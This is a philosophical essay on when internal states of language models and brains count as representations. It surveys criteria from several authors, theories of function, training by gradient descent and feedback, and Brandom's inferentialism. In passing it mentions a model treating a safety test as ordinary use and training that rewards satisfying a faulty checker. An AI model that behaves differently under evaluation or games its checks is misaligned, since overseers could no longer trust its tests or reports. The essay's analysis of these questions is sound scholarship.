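In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature. First, the state carries information about the feature. Second, the system can exploit this information, meaning that its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits the content. Third, exploiting the information enables behaviour related to the feature that is robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. Fourth, the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

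Unit $b$ fails the last condition because it has no causal role. It also reveals a weakness in Yetman's test for whether information is exploitable. Yetman argues that if a simple probe can read the information, the larger network can exploit it. A simple probe reads $b$ perfectly, but the network has no connection through which it could exploit $b$. Baker and colleagues make a related point about brains, where information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if it never reaches the rest of the system.

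Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to only one task at a time. If someone has a map of Toronto, this helps explain how she gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and how she could get between any two points in the city. A claim that a network represents number should likewise help explain its behaviour on every task where number is relevant.

*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) gives four criteria for when activity in a brain represents something. The activity must correlate with what it represents, help to cause behaviour, and be the only activity with that causal role, so that the behaviour fails without it. Activity that meets only the first two criteria might be a relay that represents nothing in particular, or one part of a larger representation. The fourth criterion is that the activity has a purpose,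 which determines when it counts as a misrepresentation.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, classify the evidence that neuroscientists offer for such claims. In their main example, a brain response $r$ may represent the ripeness $x$ of an apple, or it may represent some other feature $n$, such as the apple's colour. The response is *sensitive* to ripeness if one can infer ripeness from it, and *specific* to ripeness if ripeness explains most of its variation. It is *invariant* to colour if, among equally ripe apples, colour makes no difference to it:

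$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(x;r)}{H(x)} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(x;r)}{H(r)} \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid x)}{H(r \mid x)}$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $I(n;r \mid x)$ is the information the response carries about colour when ripeness is known. All three measures range from 0 to 1. The response is also *functional* if the brain uses it, for instance to decide whether to eat the apple.

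Researchers can also measure sensitivity to one feature while holding another fixed. In the earlier example of 100 statements, one unit is high for exactly those that people commonly assert, and its sensitivity to truth is 0.53. But among commonly asserted statements, the unit is high for the true and the false alike, so its sensitivity to truth is zero once common assertion is held fixed. Its sensitivity to common assertion, with truth held fixed, is 1. A researcher will find this out only if she thinks to measure common assertion. Pohl and colleagues warn that someone who studies ripeness with apples that turn red as they ripen may mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness if they ignore colour.

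Units $a$ and $b$ have the same sensitivity, specificity and invariance, and differ only in whether they are functional. Pohl and colleagues describe a similar case in the brain. Activity may spill over into an area that plays no part in the decision about the apple, yet still predict what the person decides.

| | Information | Use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | a probe predicts the property on new inputs | erasing the property makes the output worse in an expected way | correcting the activation improves the output |
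| Yetman | the state and the feature share information | the system can exploit the information, which enables robust behaviour through a causal role | not required |
| Baker, Lansdell and Kording | activity correlates with the thing | activity causes behaviour and has this role exclusively | a purpose determines what counts as an error |
| Pohl and colleagues | the response is sensitive, specific and invariant | the response is functional | not a separate dimension |

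### How much use is enough?

Many networks hold the same information in more than one place. Suppose the output in the example depended on $a + b$ instead of $a$ alone. For a singular subject, the probability of "are" would then be about 0.03 percent. Erasing either unit alone would raise that probability only to 2 percent, and the network would still choose "is". Erasing both would raise it to 50 percent.

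Yetman compares this with a house that is hit by a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time and burns down. Either would have been enough, so preventing one would not have saved the house, but both were causes. A researcher who erases $b$ and sees little change therefore can't conclude that $b$ has no role. She can rerun the network on the same input and erase $a$ instead, which brings the probability of "are" to 50 percent in the original network but has almost no effect in the network with a backup.

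The lists differ on the backup. For Yetman, both units have a causal role. Harding takes a larger drop in performance as stronger evidence of use, and how large it must be depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Baker, Lansdell and Kording hold that if either of two groups of neurons can drive a behaviour on its own, neither can reasonably be called *the* representation. They would have to count $a$ and $b$ as one representation, or deny that either unit's activity is distinctive enough to represent number.

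Exclusivity seems too strict as a condition on single units, because backups are so common in neural networks. Yetman notes that some training methods are designed to encourage them. Exclusivity is more reasonable as a condition on all the relevant units together, but then the researcher has to find them all. In neuroscience, Baker, Lansdell and Kording think this requires a comprehensive view of the nervous system, which is now possible for some small animals, such as zebrafish larvae. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, though they can't erase every possible combination of units.

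### Must the use fit the content?

For Yetman, the use has to be relevant to the content. A person who soaks up spilled milk with her map of Toronto is using the map but not the information on it. Similarly, if a state carries information about parts of speech, for example, then erasing it should make the model worse at handling parts of speech. If erasing it only makes the model worse at telling dogs from horses, the state does not function as a representation of parts of speech in that model.

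Erasing a state can make a network's use of it seem to fit the state's content when it does not. Networks often multiply activations together, so suppose that the output in the two-unit network depends on $a \times b^2$. Since $b$ is always 1 or −1, its square is always 1, and the network behaves as it did before. If the researcher sets $b$ to zero, the product is zero, and the probability of "are" goes to 50 percent. She would expect the same result if the network had used $b$ for information about number. But only the sign of $b$ carries that information, and squaring removes the sign. If she sets $b$ to the wrong value instead of erasing it, the output doesn't change. A researcher who wants to show that the use fits the content should therefore change what a state indicates as well as erase it.

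Harding's phrase "in an expected way" also leaves much to the researcher's judgement. It is fairly clear what to expect if a model represents a singular subject as plural, but much less clear how it should behave if it represents a safety test as ordinary use. A researcher who decides this after seeing the results could count almost any change as expected. One remedy is to predict several effects in advance. For example, if a unit represents a subject as plural, changing that unit should affect pronouns as well as verbs. Harding suggests something similar when she points out that a proposed explanation implies effects on later layers as well as on the output.

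### Errors planted by an experimenter

When the researcher set unit $a$ to the wrong value, the network gave the wrong answer. One might conclude that $a$ can misrepresent number. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes close to this conclusion when it describes Harding's criterion as the idea that "representations can be causally intervened on".

But an intervention of this kind may show only that the state has effects. In a row of dominoes with a bell at the end, the last domino normally falls only if somebody has pushed the first, so it carries information about the push, and the bell depends on it. If a child tips the last domino by hand, the bell rings as though somebody had pushed the first. Few people would say that the domino had misrepresented anything. If a state could misrepresent just because someone could plant an error in it,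 the third criterion would add almost nothing to the second, because any state with the right effects would satisfy both.

Neuroscientists also induce errors by stimulating neurons. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond most to a certain direction of motion, which biased the reported direction towards it. In other experiments, researchers stimulated rats' brain cells that respond to a particular place, and the rats behaved as though they were in that place. Pohl and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the brain uses the activity, but draw no further conclusion about error.

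Planting an error in a state can't show whether the state represents anything, because we can call the change an error only if we already know that it does. One reply is that the origin of an error does not matter. If a vandal redraws a street on a map, the map is wrong about that street, even though the mapmaker did nothing wrong. This is true, but we know it only because we already know that the map represents the city.

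Planted errors give better evidence of use than erasures do, because they show whether behaviour changes in line with the content, but they can still mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations that the network does not produce naturally. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the harmful cases, these activations trigger "hidden pathways", which lead to the intended behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

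For instance, suppose the output depends on a third copy of number, $c$, plus twice the difference between $b$ and $a$. In ordinary runs $a$ and $b$ are equal, so only $c$ matters. If the researcher sets $b$ alone to 1 for a singular subject, the sum goes from −1 to 3 and the network switches to "are", which makes it look as though the network relies on $b$. She could avoid this by changing all three units together, which gives an activation the network also produces for plural subjects. But then she would not find out which of the three the network uses.

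Harding's own test starts from a mistake that the network made by itself, not a planted one, and checks whether correcting an activation fixes the mistake. Researchers can also look for natural errors without intervening. Pohl and colleagues describe a study of monkeys that had to report the orientation of an image. Even when the image had no orientation, the activity of single neurons predicted the monkeys' reports better than chance.

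*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) identifies errors by comparing a network with an algorithm that it almost implements. If the network treats two inputs as the same where the algorithm distinguishes them, and gives a wrong answer as a result, it is natural to say that part of the network misrepresents those inputs. This gives an explicit standard for error, but the standard depends on the choice of algorithm. The same network also perfectly implements a more complicated algorithm that has the exceptions built in, and by that standard it makes no mistakes.

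Yetman would drop the criterion that a representation can be wrong. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, but Yetman replies that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else, while one who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state but can't be false.

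These examples show that an error need not lead to failure, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other. They are a less convincing reason to drop the requirement that a representation can be wrong. Calling the highway map mostly wrong already assumes a standard of correctness for it. And although a belief that counts as knowledge is true, the same belief could have been false if the world had been different.

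Harding's test also needs a standard, which she takes from the network's task. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever the unit for commonly asserted statements is high. If its task is to judge whether the 100 statements are true, it gets 90 right, and flipping the unit for the other ten would raise its score to 100. If its task is instead to predict which statements people commonly assert, it already gets all 100 right, and those flips would lower its score to 90.

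Strictly, the flips do not even meet Harding's control condition, because they change what the unit indicates about common assertion as well as about truth. Harding accepts that when two properties can't be separated, it may be indeterminate which of them an activation represents. She also accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task, and she stipulates the task. For a language model that first learned to predict text and was later trained to answer questions, either task could be the right one, and a researcher has to choose one before calling a change to the unit a correction. Theories of function try to derive the standard of correctness from the system's history.

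## The view that function fixes what is represented

A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why animals have hearts today. Hearts also thump, but the thumping doesn't explain why they are there, so it isn't their function. Theories of function, also known as teleosemantics, use this kind of history to provide a standard by which a state counts as right or wrong, whereas Harding had to stipulate such a standard.

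A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call the gland defective (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Similarly, if a state in a frog's brain has the function of tracking flies, it still represents a fly when a bee sets it off, so the frog has made a mistake. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) notes that on a simple causal theory, the state would instead represent *fly or bee*, which is the disjunction problem again.

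The standard is modest, because calling the gland defective describes it in the light of its history and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything about it. Brandom's norms, by contrast, depend on people holding one another to account.

### What the frog's state represents

A frog will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves past it. Most are flies, but some are bees, and in a laboratory one might be a lead pellet. Egan holds that the biologist's purposes determine whether the state that triggers the snap means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. Theories of function base the answer on the past, though they differ on which part of it matters.

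On Dretske's view, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the period in which the animal learned to use it. If something else sets the state off later, that is an error. Fodor objected that nothing clearly marks the end of learning, and that a bee would also have set the state off during the learning period if one had flown past.

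In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske put more weight on learning. Suppose a young frog had to learn to snap at flies. Each time it caught one, the meal would strengthen the connection between a visual state and the frog's tongue. Learning would thus make the state a cause of snapping because of what it indicated, and indicating this would become the state's function. Real frogs snap without having to learn. Evolution may have given their visual state a function, but Dretske denied that what an innate state indicates can explain why an individual frog snaps.

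Millikan's account (1984) covers innate states. On her view, what a state represents depends on its consumer, the mechanisms that use it. In the frog, these are the mechanisms that control the tongue. Their snaps helped the frog's ancestors survive when there was food in front of them, so the state represents food. The state is false when a pellet triggers it. It need not be reliable, because a few successful snaps might have been enough to keep the mechanism in the population. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the example of prey animals that often sense a predator when there is none, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. An account based on reliable responsiveness could not easily count most of those alarms as mistakes.

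The philosopher Karen Neander looks to what produces a state to determine what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein report her view that a toad's prey-detecting states have the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects. On this view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

On Nicholas Shea's account (2018), a system with representations must have a task and perform it by exploiting a relation between its states and the world. A task is an outcome that the system produces across a range of conditions and that evolution, learning or design has stabilised. The relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence like that between a map and a city. What a state represents depends on which relation most directly explains the system's success. A frog's task, for example, is to get food, and one of its states correlates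 with both dark specks and food. The correlation with specks explains the frog's success only because the specks are usually food. The correlation with food explains it more directly, so the state represents food.

| Account | What fixes the content | Content of the frog's state | Is the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | what the state indicated when learning recruited it | none from learning, if the state is innate | only if the frog learned to snap at flies or food as such |
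| Millikan | the condition under which the state's use succeeded | food | yes |
| Neander | what the state has the function of responding to | small dark moving thing | no |
| Shea | the exploited relation that best explains stabilised success | probably food at a certain place | yes |

Fodor doubted that history could settle what the frog represents. If all the dark specks in the ancestral pond were flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at dark specks were the same events with the same consequences. *Making AI Intelligible* describes this argument, and PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* calls the indeterminacy of functions the main objection to theories of this type. Millikan can reply that nourishment kept the frog's ancestors alive, and that frogs in a pond full of inedible pellets would have starved. This is a good reason to prefer *food* to *small dark moving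 thing*, but it doesn't help us decide between *food*, *fly* and *packet of protein*.

### What gradient descent selects for

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight $w$ by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss $L$, a measure of how badly the network has done:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. Goldstein and Levinstein regard gradient descent as a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce error persist much as useful traits do in animals. Gradient steps are not random, as mutations are, but they argue that this makes no difference to function, since it is clear in both processes what counts as success and failure. Networks also don't reproduce, so the analogy seems to need an extension such as Justin Garson's proposal, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to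 count retention without reproduction as selection.

Training can select a state only through its effect on the output. If a weight $w$ feeds into a unit $u$ and nowhere else, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial w}.$$

When the output doesn't depend on $u$, the first factor is zero and training doesn't change $w$. Unit $b$ in the earlier two-unit network is an example. It carried perfect information about grammatical number but had no effect on the choice between "is" and "are". The output may have depended on $b$ earlier, but since then nothing in the loss has kept $b$ accurate, so it is hard to see what could now give it the function of tracking number. Theories of function therefore include a version of the use criterion that concerns past use.

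All the weights have the function of reducing the loss, just as all of a frog's organs help it have offspring. To find out what a particular state represents, one has to ask how that state reduced the loss. In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the network predicts the next word of existing texts, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next.

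Suppose the question whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon appears many times in the training texts, followed by "yes" 80 percent of the time and by "no" 20 percent of the time. The correct answer is no. If the network gives "no" a probability of 99 percent, its average loss is

$$-0.8 \log_2 0.01 - 0.2 \log_2 0.99 \approx 5.3 \text{ bits.}$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.7 bits, when the network gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent, so training will push it towards that probability. Training would do the same if the Great Wall really were visible from the Moon, as long as people wrote the same things.

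For this reason, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Millière and Buckner agree that predicting words gives a network's states the function of tracking facts about language, such as which noun is the subject of a verb, but appears to give them no function involving the world beyond the text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also says that a world-directed function is arguably hard to find in pretraining.

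Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be a means to predicting text. For example, a network would predict the words of a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. They are right, at least, that the loss can be about text while some of the states that reduce it are about something else. Similarly, evolution favoured frogs that left more offspring, but this doesn't mean that every state in a frog's brain represents offspring.

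Whether training on next-token prediction gives a network's states the function of tracking the world depends on how closely the text follows the world. OthelloGPT's training games contained only legal moves, and the position on the board determines which moves are legal, so a state that tracked the board would have reduced the loss in every game. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that OthelloGPT may have acquired a function that involves the game from next-token prediction alone. Statements about history or medicine are different, because many writers get them wrong. If a network had to predict what most people say about 100 statements, and most people were right about 90 of them, a unit that tracked truth would improve its predictions on those 90 and worsen them on the other ten.

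But pretraining could still have selected a different state for tracking truth. Information about what is true helps a network predict the text of an encyclopaedia, and information about what people believe helps it predict an online argument. A network trained on both might develop a state for each kind of information, along with one that tracks who is writing. Pretraining may therefore not have selected for the same thing throughout a network, so a researcher has to ask what each state was selected for.

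### Training on ratings and on checkable answers

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, following guidelines that typically include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then train the language model to score well with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the language model the function of producing true statements, because its reward depends partly on whether its answers match the facts. On their view, a false answer misrepresents the world even if it is a good prediction of human writing.

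The rewards depend on the facts only through the raters. If the raters believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they will rank "yes" higher, and training will again favour a false answer. One could equally say that training selected for true answers and the raters made a mistake, or that it selected for answers that raters approve of. This is the frog's problem again, except that truth and approval diverge more often than flies and dark specks did in the pond.

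Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the raters with a program, which compares the network's answer to a mathematical problem with a key or runs tests on code it has written. If the question about the Wall is in the set and the answer in the key is "no", a network that says "no" 20 percent of the time receives an average reward of 0.2, and training will push this figure towards 1. Training thus selects the states that lead the network to answer "no" because they produce right answers, even if most writers say otherwise.

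How closely this ties a state to the world depends on the checker. If the checker is a program that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with the network's answer, it responds to the arithmetical fact itself, so there is a strong case that the state's function is to track the truth. But an answer key may contain errors, and faulty code can pass a poor set of tests, so in those cases the state's function could be to satisfy the checker. Also, if a state acquired its function from arithmetic problems, we can infer little from that about its role in statements about history.

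Such rewards often depend only on the final answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the reasoning a model writes out before its answer can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid reasoning. So even when a correct answer earned the reward, we can't assume that training selected every step in the reasoning because it was true.

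Later training also reuses states that pretraining produced. Similarly, an emu's wings descend from limbs that evolution favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Because of such cases, some theorists hold that recent selection determines function. On this view, a state that first helped to predict encyclopaedia text could acquire the function of producing right answers. But if the state didn't change during the later training, it is less clear that training selected it for anything new. A defender could say that training maintained the state, because the gradient would have repaired any damage that reduced the reward. A developer who has kept the earlier weights can test this by damaging the state and repeating some of the training.

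Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network can also acquire functions from its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a prompt that pairs a few colour words with their numerical codes sets a standard for the next answer, and whether the answer meets that standard depends on the colours. Any function acquired this way lasts only as long as the prompt.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's case for content

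Goldstein and Levinstein combine function with conditions from several theories of representation, and argue that language models meet them all. They argue that activations carry information about the world, affect the output, support sensible reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent, and that training selected them. They conclude that language models have internal states with content, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, mainly because small changes to a prompt can greatly change the output.

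Some of the evidence concerns structure. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1, along with examples that named the 1's direction. After seeing examples of only north and east, the model could also name south and west, and it adapted when the researchers rotated the grids. Other evidence is meant to rule out memorisation. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. A model trained only on games that began with three of them played equally well after the fourth.

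Sceptics object that a language model has never encountered a cat, only the word. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes the model's activations. A barometer represents a storm even though neither causes the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have told them. These replies establish a connection to the world, but a function theory also requires that training selected the model's internal state because of that connection.

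Goldstein and Levinstein also describe evidence against their view. Some researchers think that OthelloGPT chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, and Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that models that perform well can differ in how coherent their internal models are. This evidence is a bigger problem for the claim that such systems reason as people do than for the claim that their states have functions, because even narrow rules about the board require states that track it.

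A more serious weakness is that the evidence for different conditions comes from different systems. The experiments with grids show how GPT-3 responds to prompts, but they do not identify any state inside it. By these standards, a state has content only if that same state carries the information, affects the output and exists because it did so. OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board comes closest to meeting all three conditions. For language models in general, the selection argument shows that their states have functions but leaves open whether those functions concern text or the world.

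Yetman avoids that question. None of his four conditions mentions a history of selection, and he stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

### Swampman and the accidental network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living man. This copy, Swampman, behaves like the original, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the theories of Millikan, Dretske and Neander, his states therefore have no functions and represent nothing. Many people find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their reaction by asking, rhetorically, whether he would laugh if you tickled him.

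Defenders can accept the conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most of them offer a theory of what representation really is, and recognising thoughts in everyday life doesn't make us experts on that, any more than recognising water makes us experts on its chemistry. Shea's position is milder. According to Landau and Keren, he thinks Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results.

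The case is easier to state for a network, because a network is only a list of numbers. OthelloGPT, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, has about 25 million weights. If each weight takes up 16 bits, a random number generator would produce the same file with a probability of about one in $2^{400{,}000{,}000}$. A network with these accidental weights would produce the same moves as OthelloGPT. A probe would read the board from its activations just as accurately, and every intervention would have the same effect. An ordinary downloaded copy differs from this accidental one because it has its weights as a result of the trained original having them, so it can inherit the original's functions.

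On Shea's view, the accidental network could acquire content through further training. If its weights stay fixed, it can't learn from feedback, though people might keep using it because it plays well. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may also give an artificial system a function. But a theory that explains all content by function can't rely on designers' intentions, because intentions themselves have content.

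The case against the function view is stronger here than it was for Swampman. A researcher can explain why the trained network chose a certain move by citing its activations and their effects, and the same explanation works for the accidental network. If only the trained network represents the board, then representing the board makes no difference to what either network does next. Defenders can answer that content is meant to explain why the trained network has states that work so well together, not why it chose a single move. Luck is the only explanation for why the accidental network has such states.

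### Finding out what training selected for

The accidental network also shows that weights alone can never prove how they came about, though they can be good evidence. Someone who sees a network play legal Othello can be almost certain that it was trained, just as an anatomist who has never seen a fossil can tell that hearts evolved to pump. Language models reproduce some passages of their training texts word for word, which reveals part of what they learned from. But none of this evidence shows which feedback shaped a particular state.

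Sometimes even a complete record of the updates would not settle what a network represents. Two teams could train identical networks on the 90 statements for which truth and common assertion agree, one using labels from fact-checkers and the other using labels from an opinion survey. The labels are the same, so if the teams also start from the same weights and present the statements in the same order, every gradient step will be the same and the trained networks will be identical. Yet a function theorist has reason to say that the first network's state represents truth and the second's represents common assertion, because the first team's labels depended on the facts and the second team's on opinion. The two networks will give the same answer on each of the ten remaining statements, but the first will count as mistaken if that answer follows common assertion, and the second if it follows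 the truth.

One could take this as a reason to reject the view, and it at least limits how useful the view is to an auditor. If she knows a state's function, she can judge when the state is wrong, but she can't predict how the network will behave on a new kind of input. For that she needs to know what the state responds to and what it causes.

To support a claim about content on this view, a researcher needs to know how the developers computed the loss or reward at each stage of training, and where the labels came from. She also needs to find training examples for which the candidate contents imply different answers, and check which answer received the lower loss or higher reward. With saved copies of the network from different points in training, she can test whether the state already affected the output when it first formed, and whether later training changed it or gave it a new use. For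 a small model like OthelloGPT, she can collect all of this by retraining the network, but for a commercial language model, much of it is usually available only to the company that trained it.

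## Brandom on responding to a fact and representing it

On the function view, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake by the standard of what fed its ancestors, but it never has to notice or correct the mistake. By contrast, someone who judges that there is a fly in front of her can discover that she was wrong, and the American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks she then ought to change her mind. His account of representation starts from that obligation.

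### Responding without judging

Brandom points out in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* that reliable responses are everywhere. Iron rusts in wet places and not in dry ones, land mines explode under anything above a certain weight, and bulls charge at flapping red cloth. Each of these dispositions sorts its stimuli into kinds. But Brandom denies that any of them is a belief, because none of the responses involves applying a concept.

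Brandom's best-known example is a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A person who makes the same sound in response to exactly the same things has claimed something and the parrot hasn't, although no test of their accuracy with red things could tell them apart. The difference must be in what else each can do with the response.

In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom distinguishes three capacities. Reliable differential responsiveness, which animals share with thermostats, is responding to different things in reliably different ways. Sentience is awareness in the sense of being awake, as cats are. Sapience is understanding, which shows in acting for reasons. A parrot is sentient and a thermostat isn't, but neither is sapient, so giving a thermostat experiences would not turn its responses into judgements.

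Brandom applies the word "represent" to more than sapient creatures. In the same essay he is willing to describe a thermostat as representing a room as cold. He therefore disagrees with the permissive view mainly about what follows from calling something a representation. The thermostat's state lacks propositional content, the kind of content a declarative sentence expresses. Brandom thinks the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan are weakest at explaining what distinguishes beliefs from other states that indicate something.

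Feedback systems come closer to judgement than iron does. A tracking missile compares its heading with the direction of an aircraft, turns, and compares again. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom calls this kind of directedness practical intentionality. (In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something or directed at it.) He also attributes it to animals that deal skilfully with their surroundings, since the result of each movement guides the next. He distinguishes it from *discursive* intentionality, which only those who make claims have.

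So the missile is directed at the aircraft in the practical sense. If the pilot releases a flare and the missile follows it instead, the missile is not withdrawing a claim, since it made none about the aircraft. Engineers call the difference between the missile's heading and the direction of its target an error, but this error is a quantity the missile is built to reduce, and is neither true nor false.

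In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom says that a theorist can either assimilate concept use to simpler abilities or set it apart from them. A theorist who assimilates it could treat discursive intentionality as a complicated form of practical intentionality and look for the steps between them. Brandom sets it apart, so he tries to say what the difference is before asking how anything came to use concepts. This doesn't commit him to any mystery about how concept users evolved.

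### A response that makes a claim

A person who says "That's red" takes on commitments that the parrot does not. Her claim implies that the thing is coloured and rules out its being green, and she could support it by pointing out that the thing is scarlet. For Brandom, a response applies a concept only if it has such an inferential role, so that it can serve as both a premise and a conclusion. The speaker makes a move in what he calls the "game of giving and asking for reasons".

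The inferences Brandom has in mind, which he calls material, depend on the meanings of ordinary words rather than on logical form. For example, "It is scarlet, so it is red" is a good inference because of what *scarlet* and *red* mean. He thinks that a person who had no grasp of such inferences would not have the concept *red*, however well she could sort red things from other things.

Brandom deliberately uses "commitment" as a normative word. In his example, someone believes that Kant revered Hamann and that Hamann was the Magus of the North. She is therefore committed to the claim that Kant revered the Magus of the North, even if the question has never occurred to her. She may have no disposition to say it, so a list of her dispositions could leave this commitment out.

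People know many things for which they can't give reasons, so this requirement may seem too strong. Brandom describes an archaeologist who can tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds by sight but doesn't trust her eye. She checks every piece with a microscope and chemical tests before she reports anything. Her colleagues have watched her for years and know how often her first impression is right. When it is right again, they can reasonably say that she knew before she did the tests.

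Brandom accepts that verdict, which supports reliabilism, the theory that a true belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it. But he denies that all knowledge could be like this. The archaeologist's first impression counts as a belief because she can already reason with the concept *Toltec*. For instance, she knows that a Toltec shard isn't Aztec, and she knows what she could infer about the site from finding one.

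Brandom imagines a community whose members respond reliably to their surroundings but never give or ask for reasons. A visitor could use them as measuring instruments, but they could not use one another that way, because treating someone as reliable means drawing a conclusion from what she says. Brandom grants that this doesn't conclusively show that they would lack knowledge. He puts more weight on the claim that their states would not be beliefs, because none of those states could be a reason for another.

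Reliable responses are still part of Brandom's account. A child can learn to sort lollipops into piles labelled with colour words before she can make claims about colour. Once adults have found her sorting reliable, she can learn to say that a lollipop is purple and, if someone asks how she knows, that she can tell purple things by looking. Her claim depends on the same disposition as her sorting, but now she can defend the claim and draw conclusions from it.

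### Which cause a response is about

When the parrot says "That's red" in front of a tomato, the tomato and the image on the parrot's retinas are both links in the chain of causes behind its response. Causal theories of content offer no agreed way to decide which of the two the response represents.

In an essay on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's account of observation, Brandom argues that a reliable response becomes a report only through its place in a network of reasons. He uses this to determine which of a report's causes the report is about. His example is a physicist who can tell at a glance that a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, has passed through a cloud chamber. She sees a hooked trail of vapour, which the muon caused. Her response varies reliably with both the trail and the muon, but she is reporting the muon because of what she takes to follow from her report.

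For example, she will infer that the thing had an electric charge and about 207 times the mass of an electron. Neither is true of a line of droplets. If a colleague doubts that it was a muon, she can fall back on the more cautious claim that there was a hooked trail, and offer this as evidence. A novice who has learned only to say "hooked trail" may respond to the same events, but his reports are about trails.

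This also allows for error. The physicist's report was about a muon, rather than *a muon, or another particle that leaves a similar trail*, because she would have drawn conclusions from it that hold only of muons. So if some other particle left the trail, her report was false. The disjunction problem arose because a list of causes could not distinguish these two contents, but their inferential roles differ.

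A thermostat's switch depends on the bend in its metal strip, the strip's temperature, the room's temperature and, more loosely, the weather. Nothing the thermostat does with its state makes "the room's temperature" a better description of what that state represents than "the strip's temperature". If we say it represents the room's temperature, we do so because we care about the room.

For Brandom, an observation requires both a reliable disposition to respond and a response that belongs to the network of reasons. Inferential role alone is not enough, because a person could draw every correct inference about muons and still be unable to recognise one in a cloud chamber.

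### Three responsibilities and two conditions

An inferential role explains *what* someone has claimed, but it is less obvious how it explains what the claim is *about*. Brandom addresses this question in *Representation and the Experience of Error*, a lecture on the Introduction to Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). The account is his reconstruction of Hegel, but he also recommends it as a lesson for philosophers today.

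It begins with Kant's idea that people are responsible for their judgements. Brandom takes this as a responsibility to do something, namely to fit each new judgement together with the ones a person already holds. Suppose someone judges that a mushroom is a death cap. She takes on three responsibilities:

- The *critical* responsibility is to reject judgements that are incompatible with others she accepts. She must give up either this judgement or her earlier belief that the mushroom is safe to eat.
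- The *ampliative* responsibility is to accept what follows. If it is a death cap, it is poisonous, so it should not go into the soup.
- The *justificatory* responsibility is to be able to give reasons. She might cite the white gills and the sac at the base of the stem.

Nobody meets these responsibilities perfectly, but they describe what a person ought to do, so she still has them even if she carelessly cooks the mushroom. Together they explain why judgements have inferential roles. The critical responsibility makes sense only if some judgements exclude others, and the other two make sense only if some judgements follow from others.

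She is responsible *to* the mushroom as well as *for* her judgement. Whether her judgement is correct depends on the mushroom, whatever she or her friends think. On Brandom's reading of Hegel, a judgement represents the thing that has authority over whether it is correct. Hegel calls such a thing a *Maßstab*, or standard.

An account along these lines has to meet two conditions. To meet what Brandom calls the *mode of presentation condition*, it must explain what it is for something to represent, or even purport to represent, something else. A theory that covered only accurate representations would fail this condition, since a mistaken judgement about the mushroom also purports to represent it. To meet the *rational constraint condition*, the account must explain how the thing represented can provide reasons for or against what people say about it.

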